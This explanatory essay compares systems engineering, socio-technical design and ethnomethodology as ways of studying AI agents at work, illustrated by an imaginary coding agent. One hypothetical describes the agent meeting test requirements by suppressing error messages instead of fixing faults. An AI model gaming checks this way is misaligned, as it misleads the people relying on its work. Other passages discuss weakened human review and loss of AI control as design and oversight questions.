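# Systems Engineering, Socio-Technical Studies and Ethnomethodology in the Automation of Work by AI

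## Two ways of studying automation at work

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Two research traditions study how it happens in workplaces, and both now study artificial intelligence (AI). Systems engineers treat automation as a design problem. They write down what a system must do, divide the functions between machines and people, and check that the result meets the requirements. Field researchers watch people do the job at the workplace, before and after the machine arrives. Their tradition includes the socio-technical approach, which treats the people and technology at work as a single system, and ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that describes in detail how people carry out ordinary activities together. Engineers and field researchers look for failure in different places, which matters for AI safety now that companies give AI systems access to their tools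 and records.

### One installation, two sets of questions

An imaginary software company installs a coding agent. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. This one reads a description of a fault, edits the program, runs the tests and submits the change to a programmer, who approves or rejects it.

A systems engineer first asks which faults the agent may work on, which files and commands it can reach, and what happens if it deletes a customer's data. The engineer turns the answers into requirements that somebody can check, such as that the agent must have no password to the live database and that no change may reach customers without a programmer's approval. The engineer then tests the agent on old faults for which the company already has the correct repair. At the end, the company has a list of functions, the person or machine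 assigned to each, and some evidence that each function works.

A fieldworker starts by sitting next to the programmers who currently review changes. The company's process chart shows reviewing as a single step, "approve or reject", but reviewers may do much more than that. An experienced reviewer might read a newcomer's change slowly and a trusted colleague's quickly. She might also ask the newcomer why he did it that way, and he would learn about the program from the conversation. Once the agent writes the changes, she has no colleague to ask and no reputation to go by, and she may have more changes to review. The rule that a programmer approves every change still formally applies, but whether her approval still catches errors depends on how reviewing has changed. The fieldworker would want to observe that before drawing conclusions.

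Each set of questions reveals things that the other misses. A month of watching reviewers would probably not reveal that the agent's account can delete the live database, because a deletion might never happen during that time. An engineer can find this out in an afternoon by checking the account's permissions. However, a list of requirements is unlikely to include the conversations through which newcomers learned the program, and the company may notice that those conversations have stopped only when it runs short of people able to review.

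### Systems engineering

Systems engineering is the design of a complex system by stating requirements, dividing functions among its parts, and verifying the parts and the whole. The name came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, but accounts of the date differ. The *(Brief) History of Systems Engineering* from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional body, traces it to the early 1940s. Cloutier and Pennotti's *A Brief History of Systems Engineering* dates the first known use to March 1950, when Mervin Kelly, then the laboratories' executive vice president, described their organisation to the Royal Society in London. Kelly's systems engineers decided which new systems to develop, set their objectives and broad technical plans, and steered research results into telephone services.

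Systems engineering grew to a large scale through post-war defence projects. Gottfried (2013) includes two of them in a history of the field. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology managed the SAGE air-defence system from 1951, and the contractor Ramo-Wooldridge managed the Atlas intercontinental missile from 1954 to 1964. Atlas drew on some 18,000 scientists and engineers and about 200,000 suppliers. No one could understand the whole of such a project, so people had to coordinate much of the work through written specifications. In the same period, the psychologist Paul Fitts worked on function allocation, which means deciding which tasks machines perform and which people perform. INCOSE's *History of SE* lists him among the field's pioneers.

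Cloutier and Pennotti describe early systems engineering as informal. They date the first formal process, a US Air Force standard, to July 1969, the month of the first Moon landing. The Apollo engineers had worked without it. Johnson, in *The USAF and the Culture of Innovation*, credits the spread of Air Force procedures through American industry with the country's later lead in aerospace and computing.

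Systems engineering also has a narrow form and a broad form, and a criticism of the narrow form may not apply to the broad one. In the narrow form, engineers work with components and functions. They first set the requirements, then create a design that meets them, and finally verify it. They treat a person as another component with a function to perform. SEBoK's *Systems Engineering Overview*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, attributes this sequence to traditional definitions. Its editors departed from those definitions because requirements and design inevitably shape each other.

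In the broad form, engineers also model people and organisations. INCOSE's *Systems Engineering* says an engineered system can be any combination of "people, products, services, information, processes, and natural elements", and SEBoK defines such a system as technical or socio-technical. This attention to people dates back to at least 1957. Cloutier and Pennotti quote a paper from that year in which E. W. Engstrom, later president of the electronics company RCA, described engineering's greatest challenge as fitting devices to "the requirements and limitations of the people who must use them". Engineers who use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a current method for finding hazards, examine how each control action could be unsafe, whether a person or software performs it.

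Even so, SEBoK leaves general management, manufacturing and funding outside the discipline, and concedes that poor work there can cause a well-engineered system to fail. In the software company, an engineer of the broad school would include the reviewer in the model. Whether the model also includes the manager who halves the reviewing time depends on where the engineer draws the boundary.

### The socio-technical approach

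The socio-technical approach is the study and design of work as a single arrangement of people and technology, which have to be designed together. It began at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which psychiatrists and psychologists from the Tavistock Clinic set up in 1947. They had spent the war selecting officers and resettling soldiers for the British Army, and wanted to continue their work on groups and organisations in civilian life. The institute's clients later included the National Coal Board. Many of the approach's principles came from Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 study of English coal mining.

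The central idea is joint optimisation, which means designing the social and technical sides of work together instead of fitting people to a finished machine. The software company would decide what the agent does at the same time as it decides how programmers review, teach and divide the work, and the programmers would take part in both decisions. The Tavistock researchers wanted good jobs as well as good output, and they thought that a design that neglected jobs would usually lead to disappointing output.

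### Ethnomethodology

Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to produce and recognise orderly activity. At a bus stop, for example, people queue without instructions, standing so that others can see who is next and newcomers can see where the queue ends. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel developed the field in the 1950s, drawing partly on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and published its founding book, *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, in 1967. In *AI in situated action*, a review of 53 publications on AI, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) write that by the late 1960s Garfinkel had seen the value of early chatbots such as ELIZA for studying how people make sense of the social world, though he published nothing on the subject in his lifetime. The field influenced computing mainly through Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 study of people struggling with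 a photocopier's help system treated plans as resources that people use as they act.

Ethnomethodological studies differ from most research on people and computers in the evidence they use. According to Mlynář and colleagues, researchers in human–computer interaction tend to collect people's accounts after the event, through questionnaires and interviews. Ethnomethodologists study the event itself, often on video, because the routines that interest them are so familiar that people seldom think to mention them.

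Socio-technical design, organisational field studies and ethnomethodology produce different things, though they are easily confused because all three can involve taking notes in a workplace. Socio-technical designers try to improve the work by rearranging jobs and machines. Organisational field researchers follow and explain what happens to role relations, meaning who may decide, ask, instruct or correct whom. They might find that junior programmers stopped bringing questions to senior ones after the agent arrived, and that finding would be true or false whatever the company decided to do about it.

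An ethnomethodologist might describe how an author and a reviewer show each other that a change is ready. To turn that description into a recommendation, such as "install the agent" or "leave reviewing alone", somebody has to add a goal from outside ethnomethodology. People do put ethnomethodology to practical use. Conversation analysis, the study of recorded talk that grew out of Garfinkel's programme, has an applied branch that designs communication training, and software designers draw on ethnomethodology for studies of users. But Mlynář and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, conclude that it has not yet substantially changed how developers conceive, build and test technology.

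### AI agents at work in late 2026

By late 2026 AI agents were routine in software development and much patchier elsewhere. JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Among graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces a US Census Bureau estimate that 25.0% of US businesses with employees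 used AI of any kind in the two weeks to 1 November, which is a rough ceiling for agent use. Agents' autonomy also varied widely. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports from a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals that most organisations limited it. Yet 41% of the organisations in EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) let agents make or approve material business decisions, and only 52% monitored most or all of their agents in real time. Within the year, 99% had dealt with an agent's error or near miss, but that figure includes wrong actions that staff or controls blocked in time, and EY, a consultancy, did not measure severity.

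Such figures count purchases and users but are much less informative about adoption, the process by which a technology becomes part of people's ordinary practice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, documents firms whose workers used AI for their tasks although the firm had not formally adopted it, and firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it for their tasks. Two-thirds of the firms using AI relied on it only to assist with tasks, and 2% reported that employment fell as a result of using it.

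Survey evidence suggests that AI has changed working relationships little so far. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report for the polling firm Gallup, found that frequent users reported spending less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration. A fieldworker would hesitate to accept that last answer, because people may not notice that they have stopped asking a colleague a question. But a study of one office cannot show that thousands of respondents are wrong, and anyone who expects AI to upset working relationships everywhere has to explain why so few workers have noticed a change.

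### Where the approaches part

Engineers and field researchers tend to give different answers to five questions about deploying AI safely, though some engineers of the broad school agree with the field researchers on several of them.

1. Can work be specified before it is automated? Engineers need a written description of the job to build and test against. Ethnomethodologists reply that people settle much of the job as they go, so that a description written beforehand will leave out things the work depends on.

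2. Can a human supervisor keep an automated system safe? On a design diagram the reviewer's approval is a safeguard. Field researchers want to know whether somebody who approves changes all day is still reading them, and whether she has the standing to refuse one when a deadline is close.

3. Do good test results carry over into use? The coding agent may repair nearly all the old faults in its test set. Programmers may then describe new faults to it more carelessly than they would to a colleague, or hand it work that no test covered.

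4. Is safety a property of the model, meaning the trained AI system itself, or of the organisation running it? This dispute runs through engineering as well as between engineers and sociologists. Someone who tests the model for dangerous behaviour and someone who examines the company's permissions, staffing and deadlines can both call their work a safety assessment and reach opposite verdicts on the same installation.

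5. Can close studies of work guide design in time? Here the burden falls on the fieldworkers. Watching one office properly can take months, and by the time the findings are ready the company may have replaced the agent they describe.

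## The systems-engineering case

The engineers' argument begins with the size of projects like the Atlas missile, where the people who made a valve would never meet most of the people designing the engine around it. The two groups needed a written figure for the pressure the valve had to withstand. That figure also determined who was responsible if the valve burst, which was the supplier if it burst below the stated pressure and whoever had chosen the figure if it burst above it.

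Installing an AI agent is a much smaller project but raises the same difficulty. Suppose an outside laboratory trained the model behind the software company's coding agent, an administrator set its permissions, and programmers approve its changes. If the agent deletes a customer's records, the laboratory, the administrator and the programmers may all truthfully say that they did their job. Without a written statement of what each had to provide, nobody can show that any of them failed to provide it. Engineers conclude that people cannot build a large system or hold anyone accountable for it unless they state its requirements, specify how its parts connect, and test the result against both.

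### From requirements to validation

Engineers start with a need, such as "our programmers spend too long on small faults", and turn it into requirements. They might require that the agent have no password to the live database, which an administrator can check. "The agent must be safe" is no use as a requirement, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the agent meets it.

In the design stage, engineers divide the system into parts, assign requirements to each part, and specify the interfaces, where parts pass things to each other. The fault report is one interface in the software company. Engineers have to decide which details it contains, who fills them in, and what the agent does when a detail is missing.

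Interfaces need this attention because two teams can each do competent work and still disagree about what passes between them. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because ground software supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds, so the values were off by a factor of about 4.4. The interface specification called for newton-seconds, which let investigators tell which program was wrong, but it did not prevent the loss, because the teams had not properly tested the data against it.

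Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its written requirements, and validate it by checking that it serves the intended need in the place where people will use it. They verify the parts first, then the joined parts, then the whole system.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the company requires the agent to close 80% of minor faults within an hour without breaking any existing test. In trials it closes 85% and breaks no tests, so it passes verification. Programmers then use the agent for a month and find that many of its repairs suppress an error message without fixing the cause, so the same customers complain again. The agent fails validation because it meets every requirement but does not do what the company wanted. The engineers would then rewrite the requirement, perhaps to count a fault as closed only if it does not recur for thirty days.

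Engineers expect the specification to be wrong somewhere, and they set aside a stage, validation, for finding out where. This is a good answer to the criticism that they confuse the specification with the work. The weakness of validation is that a month's trial comes after the company has designed and built the system, when changes are expensive and people have promised delivery dates.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

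Function allocation belongs to the design stage. The best-known guide to it comes from a 1951 report, edited by Paul Fitts, on research for future air navigation and traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the guide's eleven comparisons. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. On a literal reading, designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

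Fitts and his co-authors were careful to compare people with "present-day machines", and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of skills as considerations. Several of their entries are now out of date because computers store far more than people do and recognise many patterns better. An engineer could reply that the comparison is still worth making even though the answers have changed.

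Later engineers wanted something finer than a choice between person and machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For decisions and actions, the model uses a ten-level scale from earlier work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank:

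1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only when its own program selects this.
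10. It decides and acts without any reference to the person.

The scale shows how little the word "autonomous" conveys. The coding agent gathers and analyses information with almost no human help and chooses the repair by itself. It edits its own copy of the program at about level 7, but it releases changes to customers at level 5, which requires a programmer's approval. If the company became worried about bad releases, it could increase human control over that stage without changing the others.

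Designers using the model choose a level of automation by first considering its consequences for people: their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error and automation, think the exercise is misconceived. Their paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002) is named after a nickname for the Fitts list, "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that a designer cannot hand one task to a machine and expect the remaining tasks to stay the same, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For instance, programmers may have learned the billing code by writing small repairs. If the agent writes them all, the programmers will find it harder to judge whether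 a repair is sound, which is the task left to them. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines get along together, instead of who does what. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Dekker's website, extends the criticism to Fitts's whole programme of training, design and automation, because the programme tried to make people perform as reliably as machines.

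Defenders of function allocation have replied in two ways. In one, De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory. They argue that it captures the main regularity in automation, that organisations automate a function when a machine performs it better than people do. They also argue that a model that included every social and psychological factor would fit any case and predict very little. They may be right, but they also say that the list is meant to explain or predict allocation decisions, and that designers should not use it to guide engineering. They therefore abandon the use that Dekker and Woods objected to.

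The better reply accepts the premise that automation changes people's work. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves written that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is why they judged a level of automation by its effects on people. But a company that asks how its programmers and its agent can get along together still has to decide whether the agent's account can release a change, or the default settings will determine it.

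Dekker and Woods are right, though, that the consequences are hard to predict. Responding to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they note a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The ten levels are useful for stating a design precisely, but they are a much less reliable guide to what people will do once they work with it.

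### What a reliability figure assumes

With the functions allocated, engineers can estimate how often the whole arrangement will work. Suppose the coding agent needs twenty steps to repair a fault, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure at any step spoils the repair. Engineers say that such steps are in series. If the steps are also independent, so that success at one does not alter the chance of success at another, the chance that all twenty succeed is

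0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (twenty times) = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

or about 82%. Nearly one repair in five fails, although every step looks excellent by itself. To succeed 99% of the time overall, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

This result depends on the steps failing independently. If all the failures fall on the same few repairs, perhaps because the agent misread those fault reports at the start, then all twenty steps succeed in 99% of repairs. If no repair has more than one failure, the figure is 80%. Assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of this range, so an engineer who wrongly assumes it for a chain of steps will usually be too pessimistic.

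The same assumption can make an engineer far too optimistic about safeguards. Suppose automated tests miss one harmful change in a hundred, and the reviewer also misses one in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful change in 10,000 gets past both. But if the reviewer has come to approve whatever passes the tests, every harmful change the tests miss gets past both, which is one in a hundred.

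Engineers have made this mistake with serious consequences. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its booster rockets had primary and backup seals, called O-rings, that engineers originally regarded as independent. But low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both, and they failed together in 1986. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the same causes knocked out the outside power supply and the diesel generators meant to replace it.

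### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A reliability calculation can account for dependence between failures and still miss a class of accidents, because it counts only failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that accidents in modern systems can happen even when every component does what its designers required.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost a few months after the orbiter. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors on the legs. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's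 load. The software most probably took the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, which more reliable sensors or engines would not have prevented. Investigators could not confirm the cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

People can be part of such an accident too. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches that detect weight on the wheels from activating. The aircraft's software therefore prevented the thrust reversers from deploying, as it was meant to do in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. The software's rule was sensible, and the pilots acted sensibly given what they believed, but the combination caused the crash.

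Older methods of hazard analysis tend to miss these cases. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a hot-water tank bursts only if the relief valve sticks and the temperature control also fails. The method suits tanks and relays but not software, which never wears out and does exactly what its programmers wrote, even when they made mistakes.

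Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how it behaves. An accident happens when the controls do not keep the system within its safety limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can an outdated process model or a missing signal. The process model in the lander's software was wrong about the lander's position, and the Tupolev pilots' model was wrong about what the reversers would do.

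Leveson's argument puts even more weight on requirements, though it may look like an attack on systems engineering. Thomas says that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, not from programmers' mistakes in implementing them. He also argues that estimating the probability that a requirement is flawed is pointless, since the estimate would only express ignorance and the engineer's job is to find the flaw. This goes a little too far, because a manager with time to examine only three of thirty requirements would be glad of even a rough estimate of which ones are most likely to be wrong.

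### STPA on a train door

STPA, the hazard-finding method that Leveson and Thomas teach, applies this model in four steps. Thomas's 2012 report uses an automatic train door as an example.

To **define the purpose**, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent. Here the losses are someone falling out of the train, being hit by a closing door, or being trapped during an emergency. The analysts then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Thomas lists three: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open when the train is moving or away from a platform, and people cannot get out in an emergency.

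The analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram with commands going down and feedback coming up. In the train example, a computer called the door controller sends commands to open and close the doors. To do this safely, it needs feedback on whether the doorway is clear, the train is moving, the train is level with a platform, and there is an emergency. Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a problem, such as a controller that must not close the doors on passengers but gets no signal showing whether anyone is in the doorway.

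**Find the unsafe commands.** The analysts take each command and consider the four ways in which it can be unsafe. For "open the doors", Thomas's results include these:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No command to open during an evacuation | People cannot get out |
| Given when it should not be | The train is level with no platform | Doors open away from a platform |
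| Too early, too late or out of order | The command comes before the train has stopped | Doors open on a moving train |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The doors stop opening partway in an emergency | People cannot get out |

The examples show that whether a command is safe depends on its context. They also show that what counts as hazardous depends on the losses listed in the first step. If the doors stay shut at an ordinary stop, passengers miss their station, but Thomas does not count this as hazardous because inconvenience is not among the listed losses. If the analysts added inconvenience to the list, the same event would be a hazard.

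The analysts then turn each unsafe command into a requirement by reversing it. For example, the door controller must not give the open command while the train is moving. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives two sentence patterns for these requirements, one for when a controller "shall" provide a command and one for when it "shall not".

The 2012 report also puts the procedure into logic, which allows a computer to search for contradictions. Let R(C) be true if the controller has to give the open command in context C, where a context is a combination such as "train stopped, no emergency, level with a platform". Two rules follow:

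- if giving the command in C causes a hazard, then R(C) must be false;
- if withholding the command in C causes a hazard, then R(C) must be true.

If both conditions hold in the same context, no program can be safe there. A fire on a moving train may be such a case, since opening the doors risks a fall and keeping them shut traps people with the fire. Better door software cannot remove that conflict, but changing the train's design might, and Thomas suggests giving passengers a way through to the neighbouring cars.

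**The analysts explain how each unsafe command could happen.** The controller might open the doors on a moving train because its process model wrongly shows the train as stopped. The model could be wrong because a speed sensor failed or its signal arrived late. A locked wheel could also slide along a wet rail, and a working sensor would correctly report that the wheel is not turning. The designers can then change the feedback, for example by adding a measurement that does not depend on the wheels.

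Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at lower cost. They also say that in some tests on systems that had already had an accident, which the analysts did not know about, only STPA found the cause. These claims call for some caution because they come from the method's developers, in a handbook that leaves out most references. There are still good reasons to expect STPA to have an advantage with software, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) extends it to ways people could lose control of AI systems. But STPA is a worst-case method and does not show how likely an unsafe command is, so a company that finds forty unsafe commands and can afford to deal with only ten has to rank them some other way.

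### The safety case

After this work has produced requirements, test results and hazard tables, somebody still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases became central to British offshore regulation after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators be required to show the regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards on their own platforms, rather than just comply with general rules.

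The software company's safety case might open with the claim that the agent is safe enough to repair minor faults in the billing program for the next six months, provided that a programmer approves every change. The company would have to support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence. A permissions audit would support the claim that the agent cannot reach live data. A trial in which engineers planted harmful changes among ordinary ones would support the claim that reviewers catch the harmful ones. A drill would show that staff can stop the agent within a minute.

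The case should also state its assumptions, for example that a reviewer has twenty minutes for each change. If a manager later cuts this to five, the planted-change trial no longer supports the claim, and readers can see why. They could not see this from a certificate stating only that the agent "passed testing".

A safety case can also be a paper exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An author who sets out to prove that a system is safe will probably find evidence for it, so the case needs a reader who looks for evidence that the system is unsafe and has the power to refuse permission.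 Engineers can fairly reply that the document allowed Haddon-Cave to show what its authors had missed and who had signed it off.

### The person in the diagram

Leveson and Thomas treat people with more care than the phrase "human component" suggests. In their example of an aircraft's wheel brakes, the crew have to decide when to brake, choose between automatic and manual braking, set up the automatic system, and take over if it malfunctions. The analysts then work out what the crew need for these tasks. Pilots taking over from a faulty brake controller need a signal that it is faulty and a way to switch it off, and the lack of either is a design flaw.

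The same reasoning applies to the reviewer in the software company. If her duty is to stop harmful changes, she needs to see what the agent altered and have the authority to reject it. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the journal Ergonomics, argues that accountability should always go with control. It gives the contrasting example of a self-driving car's occupant, who may take the blame despite having little understanding of the system and little or no control over it.

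These engineers also do not assume that people follow orders. In a control structure, an arrow from air traffic control to a pilot means only that the controller can send an instruction. The pilot may not hear it, or may rightly disregard it to avoid a collision. Thomas rejects treating human error as a random event with a fixed probability. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery in 2005, operators released hydrocarbons through a stack into the open air instead of using the standard venting system. This was predictable to anyone who knew that their supervisors had recommended the shortcut because it made start-up much faster, and that it had worked many times before.

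The approach takes roles as fixed. An analyst can ask why a reviewer might approve a bad change only after somebody has defined the reviewer's duties, information and authority, which are the same whoever is on shift. Perhaps the reviewer catches bad changes partly because a colleague at the next desk mentions that the billing code has been behaving oddly this week. Leveson and Thomas's diagrams can show that conversation as a horizontal arrow between two people, but the analyst must first find out that it takes place.

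## The socio-technical case

Socio-technical researchers would start with that conversation between desks. They argue that people rely on informal arrangements like this to get their work done, and that a new machine can disrupt those arrangements without anyone intending it. Their first evidence came from English coal mines.

### What mechanisation split apart

*The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces the approach back to research that the Tavistock Institute was doing in 1949. The government had recently nationalised coal mining, and post-war industry needed plenty of cheap coal. But output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

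*Sociotechnical Systems*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's guide to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper, describes how miners worked before mechanization. Small teams dug coal by hand from short faces (a face is the exposed coal at which miners work). Each team was responsible for the whole job and managed itself.

Machines made it practical to work along one long face, called a longwall, with about forty men on three shifts. One shift cut a slot under the coal and blasted it loose. The next shovelled it onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof, and another moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels. Each man now had a single task, and no group at the face was responsible for the whole job. Supervisors had to coordinate the work, and in Trist's account they became coercive.

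Ken Bamforth had been a miner before he trained as a researcher at the institute. On a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire, he found crews in the Haighmoor seam working differently. Better roof control had made shorter faces possible there. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men had proposed the staffing, with their union's support. Groups exchanged roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Trist visited and found high output, low absence and few accidents. The miners told him they had taken practices from before mechanisation and adapted them to the machines.

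Trist concluded that a machine does not determine how people must organise themselves around it. But the Haighmoor crews are weak evidence for this, because they had shorter coal faces as well as a different organisation, and either could explain their results.

### Two coal faces compared

The Tavistock researchers therefore looked for crews that used the same machinery but organised themselves differently. They published the results in a 1963 book, and *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, revises two of its chapters. They compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one group, shared their pay equally, and rotated among tasks and shifts by a system they had worked out themselves.

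| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Working time spent outside the normal cycle of tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence for all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |

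The composite crew produced about 50% more coal by weight than the conventional crew, but this exaggerates the difference between them because the composite face had thicker coal and a better haulage system. When output is measured as a share of what each face could have produced, the composite crew's advantage falls to about 20%. Trist and colleagues suspected that this adjustment favored the conventional face too much, since its haulage was poor partly because managers kept taking men off maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind.

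They also observed how the conventional crew lost time. Cuttermen were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set the roof supports without much thought for the men who had to move them next. About a quarter of working time at the face went on tasks that one group had created for another. Nobody objected, because managers paid for the extra work. A group that finished early could not start the next task because it belonged to another group, whereas the composite crew carried on with whatever came next.

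The supervisors' work changed too. They settled the men's pay from a price list of 170 items on the conventional face and seven on the composite face. The manager said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." One of three senior supervisors became unnecessary, and several junior ones felt that their jobs had vanished.

This was still a comparison of only two faces. Trist and colleagues acknowledged that the best conventional faces would outproduce the worst composite ones, and claimed to have established only the direction of the effect. Even if they were right about the direction, the comparison does not identify the cause, because the composite crew also had a different pay agreement and had chosen its own members. Its success may owe as much to shared pay or well-matched workmates as to rotation.

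Their second comparison helps isolate the effect of rotation. It covered two neighbouring composite faces in the same pit, with the same machinery and pay agreement and equally experienced crews that had chosen their own members. On one face the men mostly kept to a single task, while on the other they rotated. The rotating crew extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, however, one-day absences doubled among the men who kept to one task and hardly changed among those who rotated. Rotation therefore seems to have helped men cope with strain, while most of the extra output from composite working probably came from features common to both crews, such as shared pay and the habit of carrying on with the next task.

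### Why design both sides together

The Tavistock researchers proposed joint optimisation in response to a pattern they saw in companies. Engineers chose the machinery and whatever organisation it seemed to require, and managers then tried to make up for any harm with better conditions or friendlier treatment. Trist reports that managers at Glacier Metal adopted progressive personnel policies but left the jobs themselves unchanged, and that the division between managers and workers remained as wide as before.

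A small calculation shows what a company can lose by settling the technical or the social side first. Suppose the software company's agent can either submit finished repairs or propose a diagnosis and wait for a programmer to agree before writing the repair. The company can assign reviews either to whoever is free or to the person who knows that part of the program. The invented figures below show sound repairs per week.

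| | Whoever is free reviews | The person who knows the code reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agent submits finished repairs | 100 | 90 |
| Agent proposes a diagnosis first | 80 | 120 |

At present, whoever is free does the reviewing. Given that arrangement, the company chooses to have the agent produce finished repairs, because this yields 100 repairs a week rather than 80. It then considers reorganising the reviewing around the agent but decides against it, because the total would fall to 90. Each decision is correct given the other, but with both in place the company completes 20 fewer repairs a week than it could.

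An engineer of the broad school would accept this reasoning at once, but nobody has the table. The company knows at most the figure for the arrangement it uses now, and it can learn the others only by trying them. The table also leaves out whether the programmers have good jobs, which the Tavistock researchers cared about for its own sake.

### Cherns's principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, offered more practical guidance in 1976 with nine principles, which Mumford (2006) lists in *The story of socio-technical design*. Three of them suit a company that has to decide before it knows the results.

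Cherns's principle of minimal critical specification is that designers should specify no more than is essential. They should be clear about the objectives and let the people doing the job decide how to meet them. On the composite coal faces, management stated which jobs needed filling and the crew decided who would fill them. The software company might specify who can release a change to customers and let the reviewers divide the reviewing among themselves.

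**Deal with problems where they arise.** If cuttermen on the composite face left their task unfinished, the fillers finished it without waiting for a supervisor. In the software company, a programmer might notice that the agent misreads an abbreviation customers often use. Under this principle, she could correct the agent's instructions herself instead of asking another department.

Cherns expected new demands to keep changing the work, so he wanted people to treat its design as unfinished and go on revising how it was organised. Engineers also revise a design after validation, but they usually hope to reach a version they can approve and leave alone.

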